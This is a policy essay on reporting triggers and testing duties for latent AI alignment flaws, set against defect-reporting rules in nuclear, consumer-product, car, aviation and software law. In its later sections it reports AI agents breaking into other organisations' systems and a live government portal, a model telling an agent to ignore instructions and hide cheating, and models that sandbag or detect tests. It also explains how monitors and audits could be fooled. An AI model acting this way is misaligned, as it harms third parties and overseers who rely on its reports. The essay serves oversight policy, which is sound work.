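The NRC's *Part 21—Reporting of Defects and Noncompliance* (1977) requires companies to evaluate deviations, which are departures from the technical requirements in a purchase contract. A company has 60 days from completing the document that first identifies a deviation that might be dangerous to evaluate whether it could create a substantial safety hazard, meaning a major reduction in the protection of public health and safety. If the company needs longer, it must send the NRC an interim report within those 60 days, with a description of the deviation and a completion date for the evaluation.

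If the evaluation finds a defect, the company has five working days to tell a director or responsible officer, who has two days to notify the NRC and 30 days to send a written report. The first notice can therefore arrive about ten weeks after discovery. A supplier that lacks the expertise to evaluate a deviation must tell its customers within five working days of realising this, so that they can evaluate it themselves.

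Part 21 also leaves a record of decisions not to report, because companies must keep every evaluation for at least five years and let the NRC inspect it. An executive who knowingly fails to notify the NRC faces a civil penalty, and wilful violations can be crimes. The weak point is the definition of discovery. The 60 days start only when the company has written up the problem, so a slow write-up delays them.

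Even so, some companies misunderstood what they had to report. In 2011 the NRC's inspector general found that roughly a quarter of nuclear plant operators had failed to report defects properly. Operators file separate reports on events at their plants, and some believed that a defective part needed no report unless it had contributed to such an event, even though evidence of the defect was what triggered the duty to report. The NRC is revising its regulations wholesale under a 2025 executive order, so the details of Part 21 may change.

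Section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act requires makers, distributors and retailers to report to the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of obtaining reportable information. They may investigate first, but should normally take no more than 10 working days. A report is not an admission of a defect, and the commission must generally keep it confidential until there is a recall or some other formal step. The commission advises companies to report when in doubt. Companies that recall a product promptly can use a faster procedure in which commission staff don't formally decide whether the product was defective.

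The maximum civil penalty for failing to report is $120,000 per violation and $17.15 million for a related series of violations. Executives can also be prosecuted, though this is rare. In 2023 a jury convicted two executives of an American company that sold dehumidifiers made by the Chinese manufacturer Gree. They knew the machines could catch fire but did not report it promptly, and the machines had already started fires by the time of the recall. The executives were the first individuals convicted of this offence, about half a century after Congress created the duty to report.

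### General Motors' ignition switch

Carmakers must notify the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration within five working days of determining that a defect is related to safety. They make that determination themselves, though a federal court held in 1983 that the duty also applies when a carmaker should have determined that a defect was safety-related. General Motors avoided making such a determination for more than a decade.

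The ignition switch in the Saturn Ion and Chevrolet Cobalt turned too easily. A driver's knee or a heavy key ring could knock the key out of position while the car was moving, which cut the engine and power steering and disabled the airbags. In 2002, before GM sold any of the cars, one of its engineers approved the switch even though tests had shown that it took less force to turn than the company's specification required.

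By 2005, customers, journalists and GM's own staff had reported cars stalling. Engineers considered several fixes, including one that would have cost about a dollar per car, but managers rejected them because of cost and delay. They classed the stalling as a customer convenience problem, which carmakers don't have to report. GM instead sent dealers a bulletin suggesting that drivers take heavy items off their key rings.

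In 2006 the same engineer approved a stronger switch but left the part number unchanged, so colleagues who later investigated the airbag failures couldn't see why newer cars had fewer of them. In 2007, after a crash that killed two teenagers, a Wisconsin state trooper correctly linked the switch to the airbag failure. GM had his report in its files, but its investigators didn't make the link for years. In 2013 an engineer working for the family of another dead driver compared an old switch with a new one and found the change.

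GM began the recall in February 2014 and eventually extended it to 2.6 million cars. Its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths. GM paid NHTSA a $35 million fine, then the maximum, and in 2015 agreed to pay $900 million to settle criminal charges. It admitted that some of its staff had known since about spring 2012 that the switch could stop airbags from working, so the company took nearly two years to make a report that the law required within five working days.

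Unlike DuPont, GM seems not to have understood the problem for much of that time. Anton Valukas, a lawyer who investigated for GM's board, described committees that passed the problem around without anyone taking responsibility. It didn't help that a 2008 training presentation, which NHTSA later made public, advised employees to write "does not perform to design" instead of "defect".

AI developers could fail in the same way. OpenAI, for example, classed its agents' use of the German wiki as misalignment rather than a security incident. If the law requires reports of "deception", staff may learn to write "unexpected output" instead. The chemical rule is harder to evade by changing the wording, because it depends on what information an employee has and could have understood.

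### Aviation occurrences

Since November 2015, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* has required aviation staff, including people who design, build and maintain aircraft, to report "occurrences" that may represent a significant risk. An occurrence is a safety-related event that endangers someone or could do so "if not corrected or addressed", so near misses count. Reportable subjects include structural defects and system malfunctions.

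Staff can use a voluntary channel instead to report a flaw that hasn't yet caused an event, such as a confusing cockpit display. Every organisation must run one for information that a member of staff perceives as "an actual or potential hazard". Employees choose whether to report, but a company certified by the EU's aviation safety agency must pass on any report that may involve an actual or potential risk.

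EASA's guidance document *How will Regulation (EU) No 376/2014 contribute to enhance aviation safety?* gives the example of a civil aircraft design in military use. If a military flight reveals an unsafe condition in the civil design, the company must report it even though the flight falls outside the rules. The same approach for AI would cover a flaw found in testing or internal use if the released model shared it. However, the guidance excludes automatic sources such as flight data monitoring, so a warning sign in data that no one has read does not count as an occurrence.

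Aviation law relies on staff being willing to report their own mistakes. The regulation's stated purpose is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. Employers generally can't punish people for what they report, and authorities should not normally bring proceedings over an unintentional violation they learn of only through a report. People lose this protection for wilful misconduct or severe and obvious negligence, and victims can still sue. Contractors have the same protection as employees, whereas the final version of SB 53 excludes contractors.

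It is hard to measure how well this has worked. Access to the European database of reports is restricted, and the public gets only aggregated information. Fatal accidents were already rare before 2015, so even a useful rule might have had little visible effect on them.

### Software flaws before and after exploitation

Software is the closest of these industries to AI. Since September 11, 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of software and connected devices to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. The duty applies when the maker has reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used the flaw in someone's system without permission. The maker then has 24 hours to send an early warning to a national cybersecurity team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, and 72 hours to send a fuller notice. It must send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming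 available. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 2.5% of worldwide turnover.

The Act's introductory text excludes from mandatory reporting any flaws that researchers find through good-faith testing. From December 2027, makers may not sell products with known exploitable vulnerabilities, so the law will require them to fix such flaws but not to report them.

Since September 2021, China has required a company that learns of a vulnerability in its own product to report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days, whether or not anyone has exploited it. The ministry also expects prompt reports from companies that find flaws in other people's software. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free program that many companies' systems rely on, and told the volunteers who maintain it. The ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba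 Cloud for six months because the company hadn't promptly reported the flaw to the ministry.

Like a breach notification law, the European trigger depends on an attacker, so it would not cover the latent flaws in cases 1 and 2, where a developer's own tests reveal a concealed goal or withheld knowledge. A rule with China's trigger would cover both cases if its definition of a vulnerability included flaws in a model's goals and candour. China's own definition probably doesn't include them, because it concerns security holes in network products.

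A good argument for Europe's caution, though, is that a government that collects unrepaired vulnerabilities holds a list of ways to break into other people's computers. *Sleight of Hand* (2023), an Atlantic Council report by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, found that the Chinese ministry shares the reports it collects with bodies connected to the country's main intelligence agency. In 2023, more than 50 security experts with similar fears about the European Act asked the EU to drop or narrow even its requirement to report exploited flaws within 24 hours.

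Disclosing some alignment flaws is less dangerous than disclosing others. A stranger could do little with the news that a coding assistant secretly aims to please its grader. But a report that a model withholds knowledge about pathogens could be dangerous if it included the prompt that elicits it. The developer could report that the knowledge exists and leave out the prompt, at least until it has repaired the model.

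### Too many reports or too few tests

In chemicals, a low reporting threshold hasn't overwhelmed the regulator with trivial reports. The Federal Register notice *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) shows that the EPA's estimate of annual submissions rose from 343 to 552. The EPA expects to spend 3,963 hours a year on them, about the working time of two people. A company spends around 50 hours on each. The guidance limits the number of submissions by excluding findings that the EPA already has or that only confirm a well-known effect.

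The burden is small partly because screening is quick and isn't a full risk assessment. A regulator that receives more data than it can analyse can miss defects, as happened with cars. Since the early 2000s, carmakers have had to send NHTSA regular data on deaths, injuries, complaints and warranty claims. In 2007 an NHTSA official proposed investigating airbag failures in the Cobalt and Ion, but the agency decided against it. A 2015 audit by the Transportation Department's inspector general found that NHTSA was not analysing its data thoroughly enough to spot such problems. Frontier developers would send far fewer reports, but each might take much longer to check than a routine animal study.

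There is more evidence of companies reporting too little. The 123 chemical settlements and the nuclear audit both suggest this, as does the rise in car recalls when GM's penalties made the risk of silence obvious. American recalls covered about 64 million vehicles in 2014, more than twice the previous record. GM's own recalls account for much of that, and some of the others may have been over-cautious, but cars are unlikely to have suddenly become twice as defective.

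It is much less clear whether these duties have also reduced testing, as economic models predict they can. The rise in chemical notices makes a collapse in testing seem unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a smaller effect, since nobody knows how many tests companies decided not to run. The EPA notes that large and medium-sized companies send nearly all the reports, mainly because they can afford the toxicity studies that most reports rely on. Small companies may have equally dangerous products but no data about them.

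In several of these industries, other rules also require companies to test. A nuclear supplier that wants to use an ordinary commercial part for a safety function must verify the part's important characteristics through inspections, tests or analysis. If it skips this work to avoid finding defects, it can't use the part for that purpose. An AI developer has more freedom to skip an alignment audit, so a reporting duty might discourage testing more in AI than it has elsewhere.

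### Where the comparison with AI is weak

Chemical companies know roughly what a bad result looks like. A standard test of acute toxicity measures the dose that kills half of a group of animals. The EPA suggests reporting a chemical if that dose, given by mouth, is below 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. Between 50 and 500 milligrams, the decision depends on how much exposure people might have, and above 500 a report isn't normally necessary. A nuclear part either meets the purchase contract or deviates from it. GM's switch was easier to turn than the company's own specification allowed.

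No comparable number exists for a hidden objective, and the auditing games produced no agreed test for one. A developer could write down how its model should behave and treat any departure as a deviation, much as a nuclear supplier does. But models constantly depart from their instructions in small ways, so the developer would still have to decide which departures might be dangerous.

Chemical reporting rules are also less clear when the tests are new. 3M told the EPA that parts of the agency's guidance were confusing or outdated, and the EPA plans to clarify how companies should report results from newer toxicity tests. It promised a draft for public comment in 2026. Lawyers saw the programme's renewal as a chance to settle other ambiguities, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA to Revise Guidance on Chemical Risk Reports Companies Submit* (2026). These questions remain after almost 50 years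 of practice under the law, and alignment audits are far less settled than toxicology.

The older industries can also usually trust that a product behaves the same in the laboratory as elsewhere. A chemical, for example, is just as toxic when no one is measuring it. Volkswagen's diesel cars were an exception, because their software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Engineers had written that software, so investigators could find the instructions in its code, but an AI model that has learned to behave differently during tests may contain no readable instruction to do so.

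Repairs to AI models are also harder to confirm. A nuclear supplier must report in writing how many defective parts are in use, where they are, and what it is doing about them. GM could replace a switch and measure the new one. An AI developer could list every product that uses a flawed model, but after retraining the model, the developer might not be able to tell whether the concealed goal was gone or only harder to detect.

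## Reporting triggers and testing duties for latent flaws

American chemical makers must report evidence of serious danger, while California's AI law mostly requires reports only after somebody is hurt. Several other triggers are possible between those two, and at least one would act earlier than either. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) divides the path to harm into four stages. A hazard is a condition of the AI system itself, and it becomes a situation once the system comes into contact with an outside environment. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, and a harm event is one that did. The paper calls only the last two "incidents".

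A latent alignment flaw is a hazard, and it becomes a situation when the developer gives the model real work. A law that covers only incidents will therefore miss the flaw, however broadly it defines "incident". The OECD also separates AI hazards from incidents, and its definition of a hazard includes both events and circumstances that could plausibly lead to an incident.

### Harm

A harm trigger is fairly easy to apply, because people rarely disagree about whether someone died. It also spares companies from reporting problems that may never cause harm. The Reason Foundation, which praises SB 53 for its narrow scope, expects the reports it requires to give policymakers the information they need to refine the law.

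So far the trigger has been too narrow to surface latent flaws. Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that no AI agent's escape from a test environment has clearly met the definition that California, New York and Illinois share. At the August hearing on the Hugging Face attack, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53, Mission Local reported. If a state expects almost no reports, it can't easily distinguish a company with nothing to report from one that is breaking the law.

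Several governments are shortening their reporting deadlines, which would help after an event but makes no difference to a flaw that has never caused a reportable one. New York and Illinois will allow 72 hours when their laws take effect at the start of 2027. California's expert panel wants to cut the state's deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). Shorter deadlines would help in cases such as OpenAI's, where the company waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, and then emailed a general public inbox.

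### Near misses

GovAI's September 2026 policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends making near misses reportable, including those that occur during training, evaluation and internal use.

An episode at Anthropic shows what this might add. One of its models was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government. Nobody was hurt, but a model that turns to the live system when the practice one fails could do real damage on a bank's payment page.

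OpenAI's own proposal is narrower. In August 2026 it asked California to amend SB 53 so that developers must monitor models in training or evaluation for potential serious incidents, which it defined as behaviour that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, Chen reports. The word "could" lets the definition cover failed attempts, improving on SB 53. Otherwise the proposal closely resembles a data breach law, with the developer's model as the intruder. It would cover the attack on Hugging Face but probably not the visa applications, since the model seems to have used a form that anyone could submit. It would not cover case 3, where a model falsifies a log inside the company, because no third party is involved.

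GovAI's broader rule would cover case 3 if the false entry could have let something harmful through. Neither rule would cover case 1, where an audit finds a concealed goal, or case 2, where further training reveals withheld knowledge, because no event occurs in either case.

The usual objection to near-miss reporting is that it would overload the regulator. Suppose a developer's agents carry out five million tasks a month and take an unauthorised action in one of every 10,000. That would be 500 events a month, most of them trivial, and a regulator that received a separate report on each would soon stop reading them.

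Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies aggregate and anonymise reports, and giving them more time to report events that don't need an emergency response. Aggregation would reduce 500 reports to one table, but it could also hide an important entry. The first note on OpenAI's improvised message board, for example, might have been counted as just another unauthorised file access. A sensible compromise is to count familiar events and describe new ones individually. The agency would still have to sort the reports, and Ziosi and colleagues list triage of incident information among the choices California must make as it implements SB 53.

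A near-miss rule would also work better if more people could report. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that the US aviation authority's reporting systems captured 91% of collisions between aircraft and wildlife. One main system supplied most of the reports, but air traffic staff contributed 7% and added information to another 7%. SB 53 requires only AI developers to report, though outside testers may know things that a developer hasn't reported. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and Google told the public nearly two months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

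The American federal government is also working on incident reporting. According to Hoefer, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new task force, has said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and a senior Pentagon official is designing the process. Three federal agencies have published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees signs that mandatory incident reporting to Congress might win a supermajority. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* explains that California may accept compliance with a federal standard instead of its own, so a federal rule could replace the state's in practice. These plans all cover incidents, so a concealed goal found in an audit would still fall outside them unless the federal process defines "incident" very broadly.

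### Conduct that shows increased risk

SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to report any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm in one of four ways:

1. The model autonomously does something that no user requested.
2. Someone steals, misuses, releases or gains unauthorised access to the model's weights, or the weights escape.
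3. Technical or administrative controls fail critically.
4. Someone uses the model without authorisation to cause or enable critical harm.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in 2025, had almost the same list, but it covered incidents that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk, whereas SB 1047 covered incidents that increased the risk. The New York wording suits latent flaws better. If a model has had a concealed goal since training, a falsified log reveals an existing danger without making the model more dangerous, so a developer could have argued under SB 1047 that the incident had not increased the risk. Later amendments replaced New York's definition with essentially California's.

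Both bills were broader than SB 53's deception clause because they didn't require the model to deceive anyone and didn't exempt tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, told Mission Local he believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack. That's plausible, since the agents acted beyond their instructions and broke through controls. But the state would have had to agree that the attack increased the risk of a critical harm, and the argument under SB 53 is also weakest on catastrophic risk.

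The two bills also had a better deadline, 72 hours from when a developer learned of an incident or of facts that supported a reasonable belief that one had occurred. SB 53's 15 days run from "discovering" an incident, a word the Act doesn't define. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* advises companies' lawyers to define it themselves, so each company would choose when its deadline starts. Under the earlier wording, if an engineer found a falsified log that was enough to support a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred, the developer couldn't have delayed the deadline six weeks while lawyers debated what the log meant.

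One reasonable complaint about this kind of trigger is that its terms are vague. In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans after rejecting* (2026). "Loss of control" could mean a model copying itself to a foreign server, or an agent continuing for ten seconds after someone pressed stop. Arnold and Llerena think deception and loss of control should each be enough to trigger a report, but that neither should be required for one, which removes some of the incentive to argue about them. They also want an agency to have the power to refine the definitions as it learns, because a legislature can't foresee every case.

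California's emergency office reasonably says the law was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident reportable. An employee at an AI company who clicks on a fraudulent link has probably revealed nothing about a model. That justifies excluding ordinary security incidents, but not ignoring an attack by the company's own agents. Arnold and Llerena propose brief reports for a wide range of events and onerous disclosures only for the narrower categories in today's laws.

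Even a well-drafted version of this trigger requires some conduct by the model, and in case 1 the model has done nothing outside the audit. Case 2 is arguable, because the model underperformed on a test without being asked to, and doing so may have defeated a control.

### Evidence held by the developer

A reporting trigger based on evidence covers both cases. Arnold and Llerena would base reporting on the information most likely to "update the government or public's understanding of risks", including unexpected findings, signs of advanced ability in fields such as biology and hacking, and evidence that safety or security measures failed.

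It is possible to be more exact about what counts as an update. If an audit has a detection rate s and a false-alarm rate f, an alarm changes the odds that a model has a hidden objective as follows:

odds after the alarm = odds before × s/f

If an audit catches 80% of flawed models and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones, a flag raises the odds of a flaw 16-fold. If it catches 30% and wrongly flags 20%, a flag raises the odds only 1.5-fold, so a regulator learns very little from it. A rule could set a minimum for the ratio of the first rate to the second without requiring the developer to prove that the flaw is real.

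Few developers know these rates for their own audits, so a statute would probably have to define the trigger in words rather than numbers. A version of the American chemical rule might require developers to report any information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a model has a hidden objective, or is withholding knowledge, that could present a substantial risk. The withheld pathogen knowledge in case 2 would clearly qualify, but the coding assistant in case 1 that secretly aims to please its grader might not. Arnold and Llerena's test could cover it as an unexpected finding, though a developer could reply that such assistants are no longer unexpected. Arnold and Llerena accept that some findings will matter less once people understand them well. Having an agency publish a list of those findings would be safer than letting each company decide what the government already knows.

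OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* is close to a voluntary evidence trigger. It defines misalignment broadly, as behaviour inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints, and any employee can flag a case. OpenAI published six incidents under the framework in September 2026. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, the company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases have no fixed deadline.

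One of the first six reports describes an unreleased model that gave an agent unauthorised instructions during training, telling it to ignore OpenAI's instructions and hide instances of cheating, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. No breach notification law would have required OpenAI to disclose this.

According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, OpenAI's senior safety and alignment leaders still decide what to investigate under the framework, though the company says it will develop more objective criteria with other developers and regulators. A hidden objective would probably count as a complex case, so the most serious kind of finding could stay private longest. OpenAI also warned that the six reports did not cover every case it knew about.

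Developers have agreed to share similar information with each other. The agreement covers exploitable flaws, threats involving unauthorised access to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The withheld knowledge in case 2 fits the last category. It is unclear how, or how often, the companies have used the agreement.

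Outside researchers can also hold evidence of latent flaws. Shayne Longpre and colleagues have proposed standard flaw reports for general-purpose AI, disclosure programmes run by developers, and legal protection for researchers who test in good faith. California's 2025 expert report on frontier AI said companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban independent researchers, according to Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*. The proposed measures would help only with models that outsiders can access.

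Companies object that such reports would expose trade secrets. A report on a hidden objective might have to describe the training that produced it, which could help competitors. Confidential filing would address much of this concern, and SB 53 already exempts its reports from public records requests. However, Arnold and Llerena criticise state laws that restrict the sharing of internal-use assessments, which they consider among the most likely sources of information relevant to national security. If an agency cannot share a report and lacks the staff to understand it, the report may be of little use.

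Legal exposure is a more serious problem, because a company that reports a flaw gives prosecutors evidence. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely achieve both learning and accountability, since the threat of fines deters candid reports. They suggest that the two goals may need separate systems. GovAI wants to pilot safe harbours for early reporting. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, which summarises a proposal by Noam Kolt and colleagues, combines safe harbours with sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting. The combination makes sense, because safe harbours give companies little reason to report flaws they can conceal without penalty. The protection should cover the act of reporting and leave the company liable for any harm the flaw later causes.

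An evidence trigger also gives developers a reason to test less. Arnold and Llerena propose minimum requirements for the assessments, so that a developer can't avoid a report by skipping tests.

### Loss of the ability to test

The last trigger would require a developer to report, before anyone has evidence of a flaw, that it can no longer tell a flawed model from a sound one by testing them. No legislature seems to have proposed this, but the problem is well known. The 2026 International AI Safety Report found that some models can distinguish tests from deployment and change their behaviour accordingly (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026).

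The simplest trigger would require a developer to report any model that recognised more than, say, 30% of its tests as tests. This limit on evaluation awareness is easy to game. Testers measure awareness largely from what a model writes in its reasoning, so a developer could train the model to stop mentioning tests. The measured rate would fall, but the model might be just as aware as before.

It would be better to measure whether the audit still works. Suppose a developer plants a hidden objective in 20 copies of each new model and gives them to auditors mixed with unaltered copies. The auditors catch 16 of the 20 altered copies of last year's model but only 6 of the 20 this year. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 56% to 94% and 12% to 54%, so chance probably doesn't explain the drop. The developer would then report that a clean audit is much weaker evidence that its new model has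 no hidden objective than it was for last year's model.

Real flaws may be harder to find than planted ones, so the true detection rate could be lower than the measured one. The test is also expensive, though automated auditors reduce the cost. A developer that never measures its audits' detection rate would have nothing to report, so this trigger needs a duty to measure it.

A report of this kind would be a warning to the regulator not to rely on the developer's clean results, with no claim that the model is flawed. The regulator could then ask for different methods or closer monitoring. This is the only one of the five triggers that could produce a useful report in case 5, where the model has a concealed goal that no test has found. But the same report would be due if the model had no such goal.

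| Trigger | 1. Audit finds a concealed goal | 2. Training reveals withheld knowledge | 3. Engineer notices a falsified log | 4. Nobody notices the log | 5. No test has found the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | No | No | Only if harm followed | No | No |
| Near miss | No | No | Yes, if it could have led to harm | No | No |
| Conduct showing increased risk | Probably not | Arguable | Yes, if it shows increased risk | No | No |
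| Evidence | Yes, if the goal looks risky or is unexpected | Yes | Yes, if it points to a serious risk | No | No |
| Loss of the ability to test | Only if audits generally fail | Probably, if it shows that tests of knowledge fail | Possibly, if testers relied on the log | Only if the developer finds that its tests fail | The same, and the report would not mention the goal |

### Why reporting needs a duty to look

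Even if the law were perfectly drafted and every company obeyed it, developers could report only the flaws they found. A developer that finds 30% of the hidden objectives in its models can report at most 30% of them.

A law could go slightly further and hold companies responsible for what they should have known, as the chemical rule does. That would help in case 4 if a careful developer would have checked the log. It would not help in case 5 if even the best available audits would have missed the goal, because a court can't fairly blame a company for missing something nobody knew how to find.

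Legislators can still require developers to look for latent flaws. The proposals differ in what they check, which matters because a company can keep thorough records and still have a flawed model.

| Duty | What it requires | What it checks | Who could verify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Watching what models do during training, testing and use | The model's conduct | Outsiders who stage misconduct and see whether the monitor catches it |
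| Minimum audits | Searching the model for listed flaws by approved methods | The model | Licensed auditors with access to the model |
| Compliance audits | Comparing the company's practice with its published promises | Mostly paperwork | An auditor with access to company records |
| Embedded evaluators | Letting outsiders work inside the company | Either, depending on their access | The evaluators, if they can report freely |
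| Periodic risk reports | Telling the state what assessments found, on a fixed schedule | Paperwork, unless someone repeats the tests | A regulator with technical staff and access |

### Monitoring

OpenAI's proposed amendment would make monitoring compulsory for models in training or evaluation. This would mainly help with case 4, since a monitor might flag a falsified log that the staff missed. Monitoring can't detect a goal the model hasn't yet acted on, unless the goal appears in the model's written reasoning.

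OpenAI also sells developers access to models that it monitors for misalignment. The monitor reviews a model's reasoning and actions and can stop a conversation, but it can also miss problems and flag legitimate activity, according to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*. If the law required only that a monitor exist, a company could comply with one that catches almost nothing, so a legal duty to monitor would need some measure of how well the monitor works. For example, a regulator could have outsiders stage 50 harmless break-in attempts inside the company's systems and count how many set off an alarm.

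Record-keeping matters as much as reporting triggers. GovAI recommends specifying which data developers must preserve and requiring more reliable ways to attribute an action to a particular agent. When hundreds of agents work at once, investigators may be able to tell from a log that a file changed but not which agent changed it. Better records wouldn't expose a flaw by themselves, but they would let investigators re-examine past activity if a later finding gave them reason to.

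### Audits

California's SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits of leading AI companies' safety practices. SB 53 dropped the requirement, and ARI pointed out that this left the state with no systematic way to verify compliance. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028.

An audit of safety practices mostly checks paperwork. An auditor can confirm that a company ran the tests in its framework, kept the results and told the right people. Such a check might have helped word of the agents' message board reach OpenAI's leaders in May 2026. It would do little in case 5, because the company has run every test it promised and found no problems. Annual audits are also slow for this industry, because a developer may release several models between them.

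California passed two audit laws in September 2026. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations to assess AI models for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state registry for AI auditors who assess compliance with state law, and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to Random Lengths News. Of the two, SB 813 comes closer to checking the model itself. Neither law appears to require frontier developers to commission audits, but together they provide for the auditors and rules that a mandatory system would need.

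The report that Newsom released in November proposes mandatory testing. The state would set baseline standards, and licensed verification organisations would turn them into test procedures. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, these organisations would assess models continuously, with sufficient access to them, and give regulators unredacted findings. Of the current proposals, this one would do the most to reveal the flaws in cases 1 and 2, because someone other than the developer would run the tests and hold the results. The legislature has not yet approved any of it.

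"Sufficient access" is the most important phrase there. In the auditing experiments, the team that could only send messages to the model missed its hidden objective, and recovering withheld ability required further training. If the law let developers give verifiers only chat access, the verifiers would probably miss both hidden objectives and withheld abilities.

Auditors also need to be free to report bad news. Rif Saurous, of the testing organisation METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies, which can choose whether to work with them again. The expert panel suggests that state officials consider assigning auditors to evaluations, instead of letting companies choose them. It also suggests licensing auditors and revoking the licences of those that lack independence or technical skill.

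One of the panel's funding ideas works against this. It would finance CalCompute, a public cloud computing programme, through a surcharge on the fees AI companies pay auditors. Companies would still have to buy the mandatory audits, but the surcharge would make any additional audit more expensive.

A state standard could also become outdated. If it lists ten kinds of hidden objective to look for, developers will look only for those ten. The standard should leave part of the audit open-ended and require auditors to show that their methods can find flaws planted as a test.

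### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded third-party evaluators. Newsom's order that month asked state agencies to recommend how the law could require external evaluators at AI companies.

An embedded evaluator, who works inside the company, can see evidence before anyone decides whether it meets a reporting trigger. At OpenAI, such an evaluator might have read the agents' notes in May and asked why they were online. The evaluator's usefulness depends on what the company lets them see and whether they may tell the state without permission. METR and Redwood Research studied the Hugging Face attack with OpenAI's cooperation, but they had to agree not to examine the company's safeguards. Similar restrictions would limit an embedded evaluator's independence.

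AI Central's *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?* argues that audits and embedded evaluators wouldn't address the cause of the attack, which it attributes to engineering choices such as the design of OpenAI's sandbox. This criticism is fair if the aim is to contain agents during tests, but it applies less to latent flaws, because a better sandbox limits what a model can do without revealing what it is aiming for. The article also warns that such requirements act as barriers to entry, because the leading companies can absorb the legal and compliance costs. Limiting the duties to developers above a revenue threshold, as SB 53 does for many of its requirements, would reduce that problem.

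### Regular risk reports

Periodic reports are due on fixed dates, which avoids disputes over when a company discovered a flaw, and they don't depend on a release. According to Arnold and Llerena, METR and other evaluators have argued that a regular schedule saves time and removes the incentive to rush assessments before a launch.

SB 53 already requires large developers to send the state summaries of their internal-use risk assessments, normally every three months. These summaries would reveal more if each one had to list every alignment audit the developer had run, so that a developer that had run none would have to say so or lie. Each entry would also need to give the auditors' methods and access, how often those methods had found planted flaws, and what they found this time.

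Arnold and Llerena also repeat the researcher Stephen Casper's questions about the Hugging Face attack. Some would suit these reports, such as what prompts and incentives the developers gave the model and how it differed from the public version. A model that hides a mistake under extreme pressure in a contrived test is less worrying than one that does so during routine work, but a one-paragraph summary could describe both in the same words.

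The company still writes its own risk report. A regulator could repeat a sample of the audits, but only with access to the model, the original settings and staff who know how to run them. GovAI would also require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, and plans to fix whatever failed. If serious audit findings were treated the same way, an outsider would check the repair as well as the flaw. After retraining, though, the outsider would be no better able than the developer to tell whether a concealed goal was gone.
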